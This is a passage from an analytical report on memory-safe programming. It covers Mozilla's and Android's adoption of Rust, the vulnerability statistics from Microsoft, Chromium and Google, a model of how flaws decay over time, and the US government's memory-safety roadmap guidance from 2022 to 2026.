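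Mozilla called the improvement in security "a happy byproduct", and it had been much the same for companies that moved to Java. Mozilla's engineers later reviewed the 69 security bugs that had appeared in the style code since 2002 and judged that Rust would have prevented 51 (73.9%). Mozilla had rated 34 of the 69 bugs critical or high, and 32 of those involved memory. The ratings were guesses about how easily an attacker could exploit each bug, so they partly reflect what engineers already believed about memory bugs.

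The rewrite also brought back an old flaw. The C++ code contained a check that stopped web pages from discovering which sites a user had visited, and the engineers accidentally left it out of the Rust version. A test should have caught this, but Mozilla had temporarily switched off the mechanism behind it to make testing faster. This was a logic error, so no memory-safe language would have prevented it. Old code often contains years of such fixes, and rewriting it risks losing some.

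### What the 70% figures counted

In February 2019, Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, presented an analysis of the flaws the company had patched over the previous 12 years. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports that around 70% came from memory-safety errors. In July, Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) repeated the figure and argued for preventing these errors with safer languages, naming Rust as one of the most promising.

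The following year, engineers on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, published a similar number. Chromium's *Memory safety* attributes around 70% of 912 serious security bugs, or roughly 640, to memory-safety problems. About half of those were use-after-free errors.

These counts, and Mozilla's smaller one, cover different things:

| Count | Flaws included | Severity | Period | Memory-safety share |
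|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Flaws it fixed and entered in the public CVE catalogue | No minimum stated | 12 years to early 2019 | About 70% |
| Chromium | Flaws affecting the version that ordinary users run | High or critical only | 2015 to 2020 | About 70% |
| Mozilla | Security bugs in Firefox's style code | Any, including unrated | 2002 to about 2019 | 73.9% (preventable in Rust) |

The first two figures match partly by coincidence. Microsoft's count covers many products and is not limited to serious flaws, while Chromium's covers only serious flaws in one browser. If memory errors are more common among serious flaws, Microsoft's figure would have been above 70% had it counted only those. Still, the two companies counted flaws in different software over several years, and both found memory errors to be the main source.

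The 70% figure is a share of known flaws, so it doesn't show that memory errors cause 70% of the harm from cyberattacks. The count also depends partly on how people search for flaws. One common method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Memory errors often cause crashes, but a missing password check doesn't, so fuzzing tends to find more memory errors.

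Each flaw also counts once, whether attackers never use it or use it against millions of people. Miller's data showed that the number of flaws Microsoft patched each year was growing, while the number that attackers exploited had fallen steadily since 2010. Miller attributed the decline to mitigations such as non-executable memory and address randomisation, along with sandboxing, which runs risky code with few permissions. Criminals had turned more to tricking people, for example with phishing emails or fake technical support. Such attacks can succeed without any flaw in the software, so they don't appear in either company's count.

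This is better evidence that mitigations work than the vulnerability rate, but it doesn't prove that they caused the fall, since phishing may also have become easier or more profitable. The remaining exploits were mostly used in targeted attacks or before a patch existed, where a single success can do a lot of damage. Watson and colleagues put the damage from even a few high-profile incidents in the billions of dollars. Memory errors could therefore account for much more or much less than 70% of the total harm, and we can't tell which from either count.

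Microsoft's and Chromium's figures were persuasive because Microsoft and Google had already spent heavily on training, code review, automated testing and mitigations, yet memory errors still made up most of the flaws they counted. At Microsoft, the share had hardly changed in over a decade. Ben Hawkes, who led Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, said Microsoft had not previously acknowledged the limits of mitigations so openly.

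Containing the bugs was also taking more computing resources. Chrome isolates websites from one another by running them in separate processes, and each process uses memory. On Android phones, the extra processes caused the system to shut down other apps more often. A Chromium rule also forbids code from running with high privileges if it is written in an unsafe language and handles untrusted data. Developers therefore had to start a separate process for such code, and when this took too many resources, they sometimes could not release a feature. The Chromium team concluded that fixing bugs at their source now took fewer resources than any other way of staying ahead of attackers.

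Chromium listed safer C++ libraries, a ban on raw pointers in C++ and new hardware as alternatives to Rust, which it hadn't committed to using. It also warned that connecting C++ to another language would have its own drawbacks. More recently, it has begun moving some of the code that enforces the separation between websites to Rust.

### What remained costly

Rust moved much of the work of temporal safety from the computer to the programmer. A garbage collector uses computing power every time the program runs, on every machine, while a programmer only has to learn Rust once. This trade is worthwhile for a browser with hundreds of millions of users, but less obviously so for a program that runs on two servers.

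In the survey by Fulton and colleagues, 59% of respondents found Rust harder to learn than other languages. Asked how long it took before they could write a working program without frequent use of unsafe blocks, 27% said less than a week, 41% said between a week and a month, and 25% said one to six months. One interviewee needed about six months to program confidently without constantly looking things up.

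These figures probably make Rust look easier than it was, because few people who had given up on it would still be reading its forums. Zeng (2019), in *Identifying Barriers to Adoption for Rust through Online Discourse*, cites a 2017 community survey in which 25% of people who had tried Rust and stopped using it called it too intimidating, too hard to learn or too complicated. *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (2023), a review of earlier studies, found that lifetimes remained a problem even for experienced Rust developers.

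Much of this difficulty seems to come from Rust's lack of a garbage collector. *Garbage Collection Makes Rust Easier to Use* (2021) tested this in a randomised trial and found that adding a collector made the language easier to use.

Compiling was also slow, and 55% of the respondents to Fulton and colleagues disliked the long build times. This was still a problem in *Rust compiler performance survey 2025 results* (Beránek, 2025), which drew on more than 3,700 responses. Respondents rated build speed 6 out of 10 on average. On the project that troubled them most, 55% of developers waited over ten seconds to rebuild after a change. Around 45% of respondents who no longer used Rust gave compile times as a reason.

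Many of the others said Rust was no slower to build than C++, so slow compiling may put off Go programmers more than the C++ programmers whose code most needs replacing. Compile times are improving gradually. *How to speed up the Rust compiler in December 2025* (2025) measured improvements of about 3% in each of two periods that year. Slow compiling was still among the main complaints in the Rust Blog's *2025 State of Rust Survey Results* (2026), which had 7,156 responses.

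Missing libraries were a bigger obstacle in the early years than they are now. Rust had about 2,000 shared packages at version 1.0, more than 49,000 by 2021 and over 180,000 by 2025. In a 2020 survey by Fulton and colleagues, 39% of respondents still complained that libraries were lacking. At the start, Rust also had no standard way to write fast network software, one of the areas where a safe alternative to C was most useful.

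Problems connecting Rust to existing C++ were harder to fix, since more packages don't help much with a company's own old code. Among 44 respondents who had connected Rust to C, 70% found it at least somewhat easy, compared with 43% of the 23 who had connected it to C++. These groups are small, and connecting to C was not always easy either. *Rust for Embedded Systems* (2023) reports that 56% of the developers it surveyed, who write software for devices, had trouble connecting Rust to other code. With C++, one interviewee blamed "rampant aliasing", meaning that many pointers lead to the same data and any of them may change it. Rust's rules are meant to prevent this, but its compiler can't check the C++ code.

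In the survey by Fulton and colleagues, 89% of developers said they spent less time debugging Rust programs that had compiled than programs in another language they knew well. According to Microsoft's *Why Rust for safe systems programming* (2019), the company's teams most often cited correctness in general, not security alone, as their reason for adopting Rust. But even among the enthusiasts on Rust's forums, only 45% agreed that it shortened development overall.

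Fulton and colleagues point out that most of the costs come at the start, while the benefits arrive later and are less certain. A manager with a deadline has to pay for training now to avoid bugs that might appear in three years. Half of the respondents said people at their company had worried about how hard Rust was to learn, and 42% mentioned worries about hiring. Developers who had succeeded in introducing Rust advised others to start with a small project that suited the language. Android's engineers later avoided a large rewrite by using Rust mainly for new code.

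## 2019 to 2025: Android writes its new code in safe languages

Android, Google's operating system for phones, contains tens of millions of lines of C and C++. Around 2019, its developers began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) argues that rewriting the old code would not have been feasible even if every software engineer on the Android team had worked on it. The old code was also the wrong target, because about half of Android's memory bugs were less than a year old.

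Java and Kotlin (a newer language that runs on the same underlying software) already protected Android apps and large parts of the operating system. Google chose Rust for the lower layers, where it could not use Java or Kotlin. Its engineers prepared for 18 months before announcing support for Rust in April 2021. They had to maintain extra compilers and libraries, adapt the test systems and train developers. This was little work compared with rewriting an operating system.

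If the old code stays, new Rust code and old C++ code have to call each other, which many developers elsewhere had found hard. Google therefore built tools to connect the two languages and gave $1 million to the non-profit Rust Foundation for the same purpose. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) calls interoperability "the new rewrite", meaning that developers connect new code to the old code instead of rewriting it.

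Even in new code, the change took years. Android 13 was the first version of Android with most of its new code in memory-safe languages, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). Rust made up only about 21% of the new code in C, C++ and Rust, so much of the safe code must have been Java or Kotlin. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) tracks how many lines Google's own developers added to Android in each low-level language, minus the lines they deleted. C++ grew far more than Rust until 2022. The two grew by similar amounts in 2024, and Rust grew slightly more in the first nine months of 2025.

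### The fall in memory flaws

Google counts the flaws in Android's monthly security bulletins, which list the serious ones:

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of Android's flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | No count given | Below 20% |

The share started a little above the 70% that Microsoft and Chromium had reported and ended far below it. The yearly count rose slightly in 2023, when Google received unusually many reports of all kinds. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives a projection for 2024 of roughly half the 2023 number.

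The fall in the memory-safety share exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because other kinds of flaws increased. If 223 memory-safety flaws were 76% of the total in 2019, there were about 70 flaws of other kinds. By the same calculation, there were about 150 in 2022. If the other flaws had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2022 would have been 55%, not 36%. It isn't clear why they increased. People who search for flaws may have turned to other kinds once memory errors became harder to find.

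Android's total number of reported flaws hardly changed between 2019 and 2022, at around 20 a month. But memory flaws tend to be more severe than other flaws. In 2022 they made up 36% of the flaws in Android's security bulletins, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. A flaw in a permission check usually exposes one particular kind of information, and only to an app already on the phone, while a memory flaw can give an attacker control of a whole program and often a way into another.

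Actual attacks are a better guide to how dangerous flaws are than severity ratings. Google reports that memory errors accounted for 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were known to have exploited over the previous few years. Replacing memory errors with an equal number of logic errors would therefore still have made phones safer.

### Why it helps to change only the new code

Flaws became rarer even though most of Android was still C and C++, because people keep finding flaws in old code and engineers fix them. If they find about the same fraction of the remaining flaws every year, the number left in a given piece of code falls exponentially. New unsafe code adds more flaws, but if programmers stop writing it, the total shrinks without anyone replacing the old code.

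Google's argument draws on *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which studied 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. It is usually hard to tell when a flaw entered a program, so the paper estimated the date from the lines that each fix touched. It used the project's records to find when programmers had last changed those lines or neighbouring ones, then took a weighted average of the dates. In a test on 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known, the method was often wrong by years for a single flaw, but it overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

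The average flaw lasted 1,501 days, about four years, before someone fixed it. An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, and 98% of the flaws fell within that range. On that curve, engineers fix half of the flaws within 1,041 days. Memory flaws lasted about as long as other flaws in the same project.

Google calculates from these lifetimes that new code has 3.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. The ratio rises to 7.4 with the shorter average lifetime of 2.5 years that Google has seen in Android and Chromium.

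A small model shows how this works. Let V(t) be the number of undiscovered flaws in a program at the start of year t, and τ the average number of years that a flaw lasts:

V(t+1) = V(t) · e^(−1/τ) + new flaws

Suppose that τ is 4 years and programmers add 100 flaws a year. Each year people find and fix about 22% of the flaws, since e^(−1/4) is about 0.78. The total settles at 452, because 22% of 452 is 100 and the fixes then balance the additions. Now suppose that the programmers write most new code in a safe language and add only 20 flaws a year:

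| Years after the change | Flaws in the program | Flaws fixed in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 452 | 100 |
| 1 | 372 | 82 |
| 2 | 310 | 69 |
| 5 | 194 | 43 |
| 10 | 120 | 27 |

These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate for Android. The total falls by more than half in five years without anyone rewriting old code, and eventually levels off at about 90.

In the same model, rewriting old code does much worse if programmers don't also change how they write new code. If they replace half of the old code overnight with flawless code but keep adding 100 flaws a year, the total drops to 226 flaws, then rises to 387 after five years.

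Google ran a more detailed simulation in which the program doubled in size every six years, flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, and new code took ten years to move to safe languages. The amount of unsafe code kept growing, but the number of memory flaws ended up much lower.

How quickly this works depends heavily on how long flaws last. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws lasted about two years on average in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL. If programmers cut new flaws by 80%, as in the example, 27% of the original total would remain after five years at Chromium's pace, and 59% at OpenSSL's. The approach also relies on old code staying in use while people search it for flaws, but AI developers replace their models much more often.

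The decay may also be slower than the study suggests. A growing program has more young flaws than old ones partly because programmers have written more code recently, so the flaws that people fix tend to be young. If the number of new flaws doubled every six years, as the code does in Google's simulation, an observed average of four years would correspond to a true average of nearly eight.

Another problem is that the study could include only flaws that somebody had found and fixed, so old code could look safe because people had stopped examining it. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt this, since they don't think people search old code very differently from even older code. But they also found that the average lifetime of a flaw was rising by about 43 days a year, and saw no evidence that programmers were introducing significantly fewer flaws. Some old flaws may remain undiscovered until search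 tools improve.

### How much of the fall came from the languages

Decay also limits how fast the number of flaws can fall. Suppose Android's developers had added no memory flaws after 2019, and the number found each year had fallen in proportion to the number left. If flaws lasted four years on average, the number found would have fallen from 223 in 2019 to 64 in 2024. If they lasted 2.5 years on average, it would have fallen to 30.

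The projected count for 2024 was 36, even though the developers kept adding C++ throughout. The change of language for new code is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, even with the shorter lifetime. The timing also suggests this, because the count was already down 62% in 2022, a year after Google announced support for Rust, though new Java and Kotlin code probably contributed to that drop.

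Google had also improved its defences for C and C++. It fuzzed more of the old code and used tools that detect some memory errors on phones. It introduced Scudo, a hardened version of the allocator, the part of the system that hands out blocks of memory. Google says its results were better than the simulation predicted, and suggests that this work may be the reason.

Google nevertheless considers the change of language a major factor, because other projects had used the same tools without a large shift in the kinds of flaws they found. The comparison is useful, though Google doesn't name the projects. Google's view also fits the continued fall after 2022, when Rust was replacing much more new C++. The languages probably account for much of the fall, but the data can't separate their effect from that of the tools.

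### Rollbacks and review time

By 2025, Android's developers were adding enough Rust to compare the work it took with the work C++ took. Before a change enters Android, another engineer reviews it and may ask for revisions. If it causes trouble afterwards, engineers withdraw it, which is called rolling it back. A rollback can hold up other teams and lead to a formal investigation.

Vander Stoep reports that engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of the same size. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions.

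The comparison matches Rust and C++ changes by size, using four sizes from extra small to large. It includes only changes to Google's own code by Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust usually does slightly more in the same number of lines, so this matching gives C++ a small advantage.

The two groups still differ in some ways. Their developers overlap but are not all the same people, and Vander Stoep does not compare each developer's Rust with the same developer's C++. The tasks differ too. Rust changes more often go into recently designed components, while a C++ change may go into twenty-year-old code that many other parts of the system depend on, where a change in any language is more likely to break something.

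Rust's rollback rate kept falling between 2023 and 2025, while its use grew. This counts against another possible explanation for the results, that the first developers to use Rust were unusually skilled or keen. If that were the reason, Rust's advantage should have shrunk as more ordinary users joined them. Vander Stoep suspects that review became faster because the team was gaining experience with the language.

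Vander Stoep concludes that "the safer path is now also the faster one". The data don't fully support this, because they start at code review and leave out the time developers spent learning Rust, writing the code and waiting for it to compile. But the fourfold difference in rollbacks is large enough that Rust could save a team time even if it took noticeably longer to write.

Rust can also reduce run-time overhead by making some sandboxes unnecessary. Android's developers wrote the software for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, in Rust and ran it inside an existing process, which saved several megabytes of memory. Chromium's QR code generator became 20 times faster after developers moved it to Rust and removed the sandbox. These are favourable examples, but they show that comparing Rust with unsandboxed C++ can overstate the overhead of safety.

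### Is Rust code a thousand times safer?

As of 2022, Google had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code. In 2025 it nearly released one, a buffer overflow in the `unsafe` code of CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes AVIF images.

Scudo made the flaw unexploitable by placing guard pages, which no program may read or write, around the block of memory. When the overflow reached a guard page, the program crashed instead of damaging other data. The crash report did not clearly show what had happened, which slowed the investigation, but engineers fixed the bug before any public release. Some phone makers use a different allocator, and Google is trying to make Scudo mandatory.

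Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by then, so one flaw works out to 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines. Vander Stoep puts the historical figure for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million. That is 5,000 times as high, though Vander Stoep more cautiously describes the difference as "more than 1000x".

A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. If flaws occur independently at a steady rate, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is an average of about 5.6 flaws in the same amount of code, or 1.1 per million lines. Even that is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

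The figure of 1,000 is a bigger problem. In 2022, Google reported more than one flaw per thousand lines in "many" of its C and C++ components, such as media, Bluetooth and NFC (the radio used for contactless payment). These components handle data from outside the phone, and attackers and researchers have studied them closely. If all of Android's old code had the same density of flaws, even 20 million lines would have contained 20,000 memory flaws, about 90 times as many as the bulletins listed in 2019. Google's density therefore probably describes the worst components, or includes many flaws that never appeared in a bulletin.

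The Rust code is also young. Android had 1.5 million lines of it in late 2022, so most of the 5 million lines were less than three years old in 2025. If flaws take four years to find on average, people would have found only about a third of the flaws in code that is a year and a half old. They may have examined the new code more closely than usual, in which case they would have found a larger share.

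The choice of which components to write in Rust could bias the result in either direction. Developers used Rust for sensitive jobs, such as storing encryption keys, so they did not just pick the easy ones. But they often started with a clean design, and new C++ written that way might also have had fewer flaws than the old code. Google's 2022 count of Rust lines also included open-source libraries that the components used, and attackers may be unable to reach some of that code.

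A rough test is to assume that the typical density of flaws in C and C++ code is a tenth of Google's figure, and that two thirds of the flaws in the Rust code are still hidden. The difference then shrinks from 5,000-fold to about 170-fold, or to about 30-fold if the upper end of the statistical range is used as well. So the evidence for a very large improvement is strong, but the thousandfold figure depends on a comparison that probably favours Rust.

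The `unsafe` blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If they had the same flaw rate as C and C++, 100 per million lines, they would contain 20 flaws, and people should have found six or seven by now, but they have found one. Vander Stoep suggests that the blocks are safer than C because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, reviewers pay them more attention and each one is small enough to understand on its own.

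Google has an interest in these results, since it chose the policy, helps fund Rust and wants people to trust Android. Anyone can check the flaws in the public bulletins, but outsiders can't check the rollback rates and review times, which come from internal records. In Google's favour, it published the CrabbyAVIF bug even though the bug had never reached users and ended a perfect record.

### What the policy does not reach

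Android still has serious memory flaws. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) describes a buffer overflow in a C++ file that might let an attacker run code on a phone without the user doing anything. It was one of 216 flaws in the November 2026 bulletin, and Google rated 23 of them critical.

A month earlier, the number was only 25, according to Arghire (2026) in *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*. A single bulletin is a poor guide to the trend because the totals vary so much. The totals also don't show how many of the flaws involved memory.

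Other companies supply some of the code on an Android phone, and Google doesn't control which languages they use. The November bulletin included critical flaws in modem software from the chip maker MediaTek, which described them as writes outside the bounds of memory.

Fixing a flaw in Android's source code also doesn't fix it on every phone. Phone makers and carriers send out updates on their own schedules, and the oldest phones may get none. A researcher cited by The Hacker News found that a single malformed text message could crash a phone's calling software and cut off an emergency call. According to the researcher, phones with Android 12 and 13 run the same faulty code but don't receive the fix that newer versions get.

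## 2022 to 2026: governments ask software makers to switch

Google moved Android's new code to safer languages without a government telling it to. From late 2022, US agencies and their allies tried to persuade other software makers to make similar changes. They began with general advice and later asked companies to publish plans by a set date, but they never made any of it compulsory.

### A consumer group and an intelligence agency

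On 27 October 2022, Consumer Reports, a US non-profit known for testing cars and household goods, held an online meeting on how to spread memory-safe languages. About 25 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and the government attended. One was Bob Lord of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

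Consumer Reports usually advises people on what to buy and how to stay safe online. It took up memory safety because people can't avoid these flaws by changing their habits or choosing another product.

Participants from industry said that companies had no social or commercial incentive to fix a problem this large, so the group discussed how to create one. Campaigners could rank companies by their memory flaws, though companies might then try to improve their scores instead of their users' safety. Products could also carry something like a nutrition label, showing the share of code written in a safe language or tested by fuzzing.

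The government could also use its power as a customer. It could require safe languages for new components built to order, though it couldn't insist on fully memory-safe routers, because nobody made any. It could also ask bidders for a roadmap, which is a plan for eliminating unsafe code from their products over time. The meeting's report recommended that companies publish roadmaps voluntarily, and expressed hope that Microsoft and Apple in particular would do so.

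On 10 November 2022, two weeks after the meeting, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published an information sheet called *Software Memory Safety* (NSA, 2022). The NSA is an electronic spying agency that also helps protect sensitive government systems. The sheet's advice was mild. According to a summary by WA SOC (2022), a cybersecurity centre of the Western Australian government, it said organisations should consider a "strategic shift" to a memory-safe language "when possible". The NSA set no date and did not ask anyone to report back.

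### The roadmap request

CISA took up the roadmap idea as part of a campaign called Secure by Design, which aimed to make software companies, rather than their customers, responsible for security. In a blog post, CISA asked companies to make eliminating memory flaws a top-level goal and warned the industry not to "kick the can down the road another decade".

CISA (2023) published a full guide, *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, on 6 December, together with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, the UK and New Zealand. They addressed it to senior executives at every software maker, because switching languages takes years and needs money and staff from many departments. They asked for a published roadmap with:

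- phases that have dates and measurable outcomes
- a date after which the company will write all new code in a memory-safe language
- a plan for training developers
- a plan for the C and C++ libraries that the company gets from others
- regular progress updates, perhaps every three or six months
- a promise to state the type of coding error behind every flaw the company publishes

They also wanted each company to publicly name a senior person who would be responsible.

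Nobody can count memory flaws reliably unless software makers state the type of each error. Participants in the Consumer Reports meeting had complained that Apple's security bulletins did not give enough detail to tell memory flaws from logic errors. CISA and its partners noted that some prominent companies still left this information out.

The agencies relied mainly on the Microsoft, Chromium and Mozilla counts, which cover known flaws rather than attacks. They also cited Google's Project Zero, which attributed 67% of the zero-days of 2021 to memory errors. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, so this figure reflects actual harm more closely, although it includes only detected attacks.

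They acknowledged that switching would require significant investment, that garbage collection could cause unpredictable delays, and that small industrial devices often had no suitable safe language. They also described a loop that keeps C in use. Companies with a lot of C code hire people who know C, so universities teach it, which leaves fewer suitable hires for companies that want to switch.

They suggested beginning with small new projects and then replacing the riskiest old components, which was close to what Android had been doing. They also suggested running an old component and its replacement side by side until both consistently gave the same output. This could catch some of the mistakes that rewriting introduces, such as the missing privacy check in Firefox's style engine, if the test inputs exercise the missing feature.

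The White House added its support in February 2024 with *Back to the Building Blocks*, a nonbinding report by the Office of the National Cyber Director. The report called the choice of programming language the most effective place to act against memory flaws, and also recommended safer hardware and mathematical proofs about programs. It gave spacecraft software as an example of where some makers could not switch yet. Such software needs close control of the machine and predictable timing, which rules out garbage collection. Rust met these requirements but had not yet been proven in space.

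Four months later, CISA and its partners published a study of open-source software. *CISA, partners release findings from investigation into memory safety code risks* (Friedman, 2024) describes the study as a starting point for companies writing roadmaps. The study found that 52% of the 172 important projects it covered contained code in a memory-unsafe language. A company could therefore write all its own code in Rust and still ship a lot of unsafe code from open-source projects. It might not have the staff to replace that code, or the authority to change other people's projects.

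Governments also paid for some of the technical work. The UK put £70 million into a programme for memory-safe hardware, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds tools that translate C into Rust.

### A pledge that companies could keep without touching memory safety

CISA launched a separate pledge for makers of business software in May 2024. GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA's Secure-by-Design Pledge* lists Microsoft and Google among the first signers. The number of signers later grew to 367, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a blog post by the security company Bright Defense.

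Signers of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promised to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals within a year. One goal was to reduce "entire classes of vulnerability", and the pledge gives three examples: memory flaws; SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query; and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in other people's browsers.

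Companies could choose which class of flaw to work on, so a signer could meet every goal in the pledge without reducing its memory flaws. The other six goals covered areas such as default passwords, security updates and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

This flexibility was sensible, because many business applications are already written in Java or C#, and SQL injection is a bigger risk to them than memory errors. But it means that we can learn little about memory safety from the number of signers. The pledge also wasn't legally binding, and CISA neither enforced it nor checked whether companies kept it.

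### The date

The wording became much stronger in October 2024. CISA and the FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* listed practices that the agencies considered exceptionally risky, especially in software for critical infrastructure, and put memory-unsafe languages first.

"Product Security Bad Practices", published by the US agencies CISA and the FBI in October 2024, called it "dangerous" to develop a new product line in C or C++ when a memory-safe language was readily available, and said that doing so significantly raised the risk to national security, the economy and public health. It said the same of failing to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026 for existing products written in unsafe languages. Products whose makers had announced that support would end before 2030 were exempt from the roadmap requirement.

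They asked for less in these roadmaps than the 2023 guide had. A company had to explain how it would eliminate memory flaws in its most important code, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption. It also had to show that its plan would reduce these flaws significantly, and to make a reasonable effort to follow it. It did not have to name an executive or say when it would stop writing new C++.

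The agencies had told companies that the listed practices endangered the country, but the same document states that it is "non-binding" and does not require companies to avoid them.

CISA and the FBI revised the guidance on 17 January 2025, after receiving 78 public comments. The revised *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) moved the date from the warning to the recommended action, which is to publish a roadmap "by the end of 2025", but left it the same for practical purposes. The agencies also added a note acknowledging that migration takes a lot of time and money, and suggested that companies write new components in memory-safe languages and use compiler or hardware protections for the rest.

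Companies could ignore the guidance, but Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, calls it controversial and reports that people in the industry saw it as a possible basis for software liability. Courts often ask whether a company took reasonable precautions, and an official list of dangerous practices could help a plaintiff argue that it didn't, even if the list itself imposes no duty. That gave companies some reason to care about the date, although Congress has not passed a law that makes software makers generally liable for security flaws.

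In February, CISA and the FBI followed up with an alert about buffer overflows. They complained that many manufacturers still used unsafe practices even though effective protections were well known (quoted in Livesay, 2025, *CISA, FBI publish secure by design alert on memory safety*).

Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had led Secure by Design together, announced in April 2025 that they were leaving CISA. In June, the NSA and CISA published a 19-page guide called *Memory Safe Languages*. NSA (2025) urged organisations to consider whether safe languages were "practical for their circumstances". It stressed that organisations did not have to rewrite all their existing code. Where switching was not feasible, the guide suggested ways to make unsafe languages safer. CISA (2025) encouraged companies, universities and government bodies to support adoption.

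The June guide was closer in tone to the NSA's advice of 2022 than to the warnings of October 2024. It was mainly advice for organisations on how to switch, and the roadmap date still stood, so the softer tone may not reflect the departures or the new administration.

Outside experts generally favoured the gradual approach too. *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (Fozi, 2025) quotes Daniel Aranki of the University of California, Berkeley, who recommended rewriting old code piece by piece. Stuart Madnick of MIT thought that faster and cheaper computers had made the overhead of safe languages less of a concern for many applications. He made exceptions for programs that need a lot of computing power, where even a small slowdown is expensive, and for some defence systems.

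### What happened when the date passed

Some companies did publish roadmaps. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop and Acrobat, updated its roadmap on 24 November 2025, about five weeks before the date. It covers the company's desktop products, which have over 80 million monthly users. Adobe wrote that the roadmap was designed to align with CISA's guidance, but it lacks most of what the agencies asked for in 2023:

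| What the agencies asked for in 2023 | Adobe's roadmap |
|---|---|
| Phases with dates and outcomes | Three groups of measures, without dates |
| A date after which all new code is in a safe language | No date; Rust and Swift for new "safety-critical components" |
| Training plan | None |
| Plan for outside libraries | Automatic lists of the components in each product, to find flaws in them faster |
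| Regular progress updates | None promised |
| Type of error stated for every published flaw | Not mentioned |
| Named senior person | None |

Adobe comes closer to meeting the later, shorter request. It identifies its most dangerous code, the parts that open files from untrusted sources, and plans to rewrite the riskiest of these or to fuzz and sandbox them. It is also "exploring ways" to cut new C and C++ in safety-critical code to a fraction of current levels. But Adobe gives no dates or starting figure, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has kept to its plan.

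F5, which makes equipment for managing network traffic, also published a roadmap. F5 describes it as an "evolutionary journey" in which the company steadily shrinks its high-risk unsafe code. The company promises to use memory-safe languages "where appropriate", a commitment it can keep while changing very little.

Counting documents called roadmaps would also be misleading. Google had described its strategy in detail by 2024, and its figures for Android are far more informative than Adobe's list of measures. Writing a roadmap was easy for a company that was already switching, but a company could also publish one before it had begun.

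Nobody seems to have made an official count of the companies that met the deadline. *CISA Secure-by-Design Pledge and the January 2026 Memory-Safety Deadline*, a set of notes by tamnd for the design of a new programming language, describes compliance as of May 2026 as inconsistent and reports that CISA had published no overall list of who had met the date. One programmer's notes are weak evidence about compliance, but without a list it is very hard to say what share of companies published a roadmap.

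The guidance set no penalty, and a company that ignored the date broke no rule. CISA would have had to check which companies missed the date before it could embarrass them. Customers could still have asked for a roadmap before buying, and the US government is a very large customer. Participants in the Consumer Reports meeting had suggested making a roadmap a condition of winning government contracts, but the guidance did not do so.

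In August 2026, after the date had passed, CISA published a review of flaws from the previous two fiscal years. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that CISA again urged software makers to eliminate common classes of flaw and to publish roadmaps for the rest.

Governments reasoned that a few familiar kinds of mistake cause many of the flaws that attackers use. In CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited, 41.5% of entries belonged to types that had appeared in nearly every annual list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses since 2019. Eliminating a whole type of flaw also removes instances that nobody has found yet, which patching can't do.

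The 41.5% figure covers more than memory safety, because the persistent types of flaw also included injection, poor input checking and broken access control. Most break-ins during the period came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for systems with known flaws, and faster updates would have prevented many of these break-ins. The review is good support for the general approach of removing classes of flaw, but it doesn't show that every company should put memory safety first.

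On 9 November 2026, Zabierek and Lord launched the Software Safety Institute, a non-profit. *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) credits them with helping to persuade hundreds of companies to sign the pledge. The institute plans to measure the state of software security, change the market and policy incentives behind it, and raise public expectations.

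In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) blame an industry that rewards speed to market over customers' safety. The diagnosis is much the same as in Lord's meeting with Consumer Reports four years earlier. One of the institute's first projects was a response to a US government consultation on the national database of software flaws. The response recommends making software makers accountable for the quality of the database's records. The institute's first podcast series, released for the thirtieth anniversary of *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, is called "The Bug We Let Live".

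### The trade group's objections

BSA, a trade association for software companies whose members include Microsoft, had set out its doubts in September 2023 in *Memory Safety: A Call for Strategic Adoption*. It wanted companies to prioritise new code and asked for better tools and more training for developers. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a reply, *The Great Despiser*, by its Digital Forensic Research Lab. The reply accepts BSA's recommendations as reasonable but criticises the arguments for them, mainly because BSA gave no data or citations.

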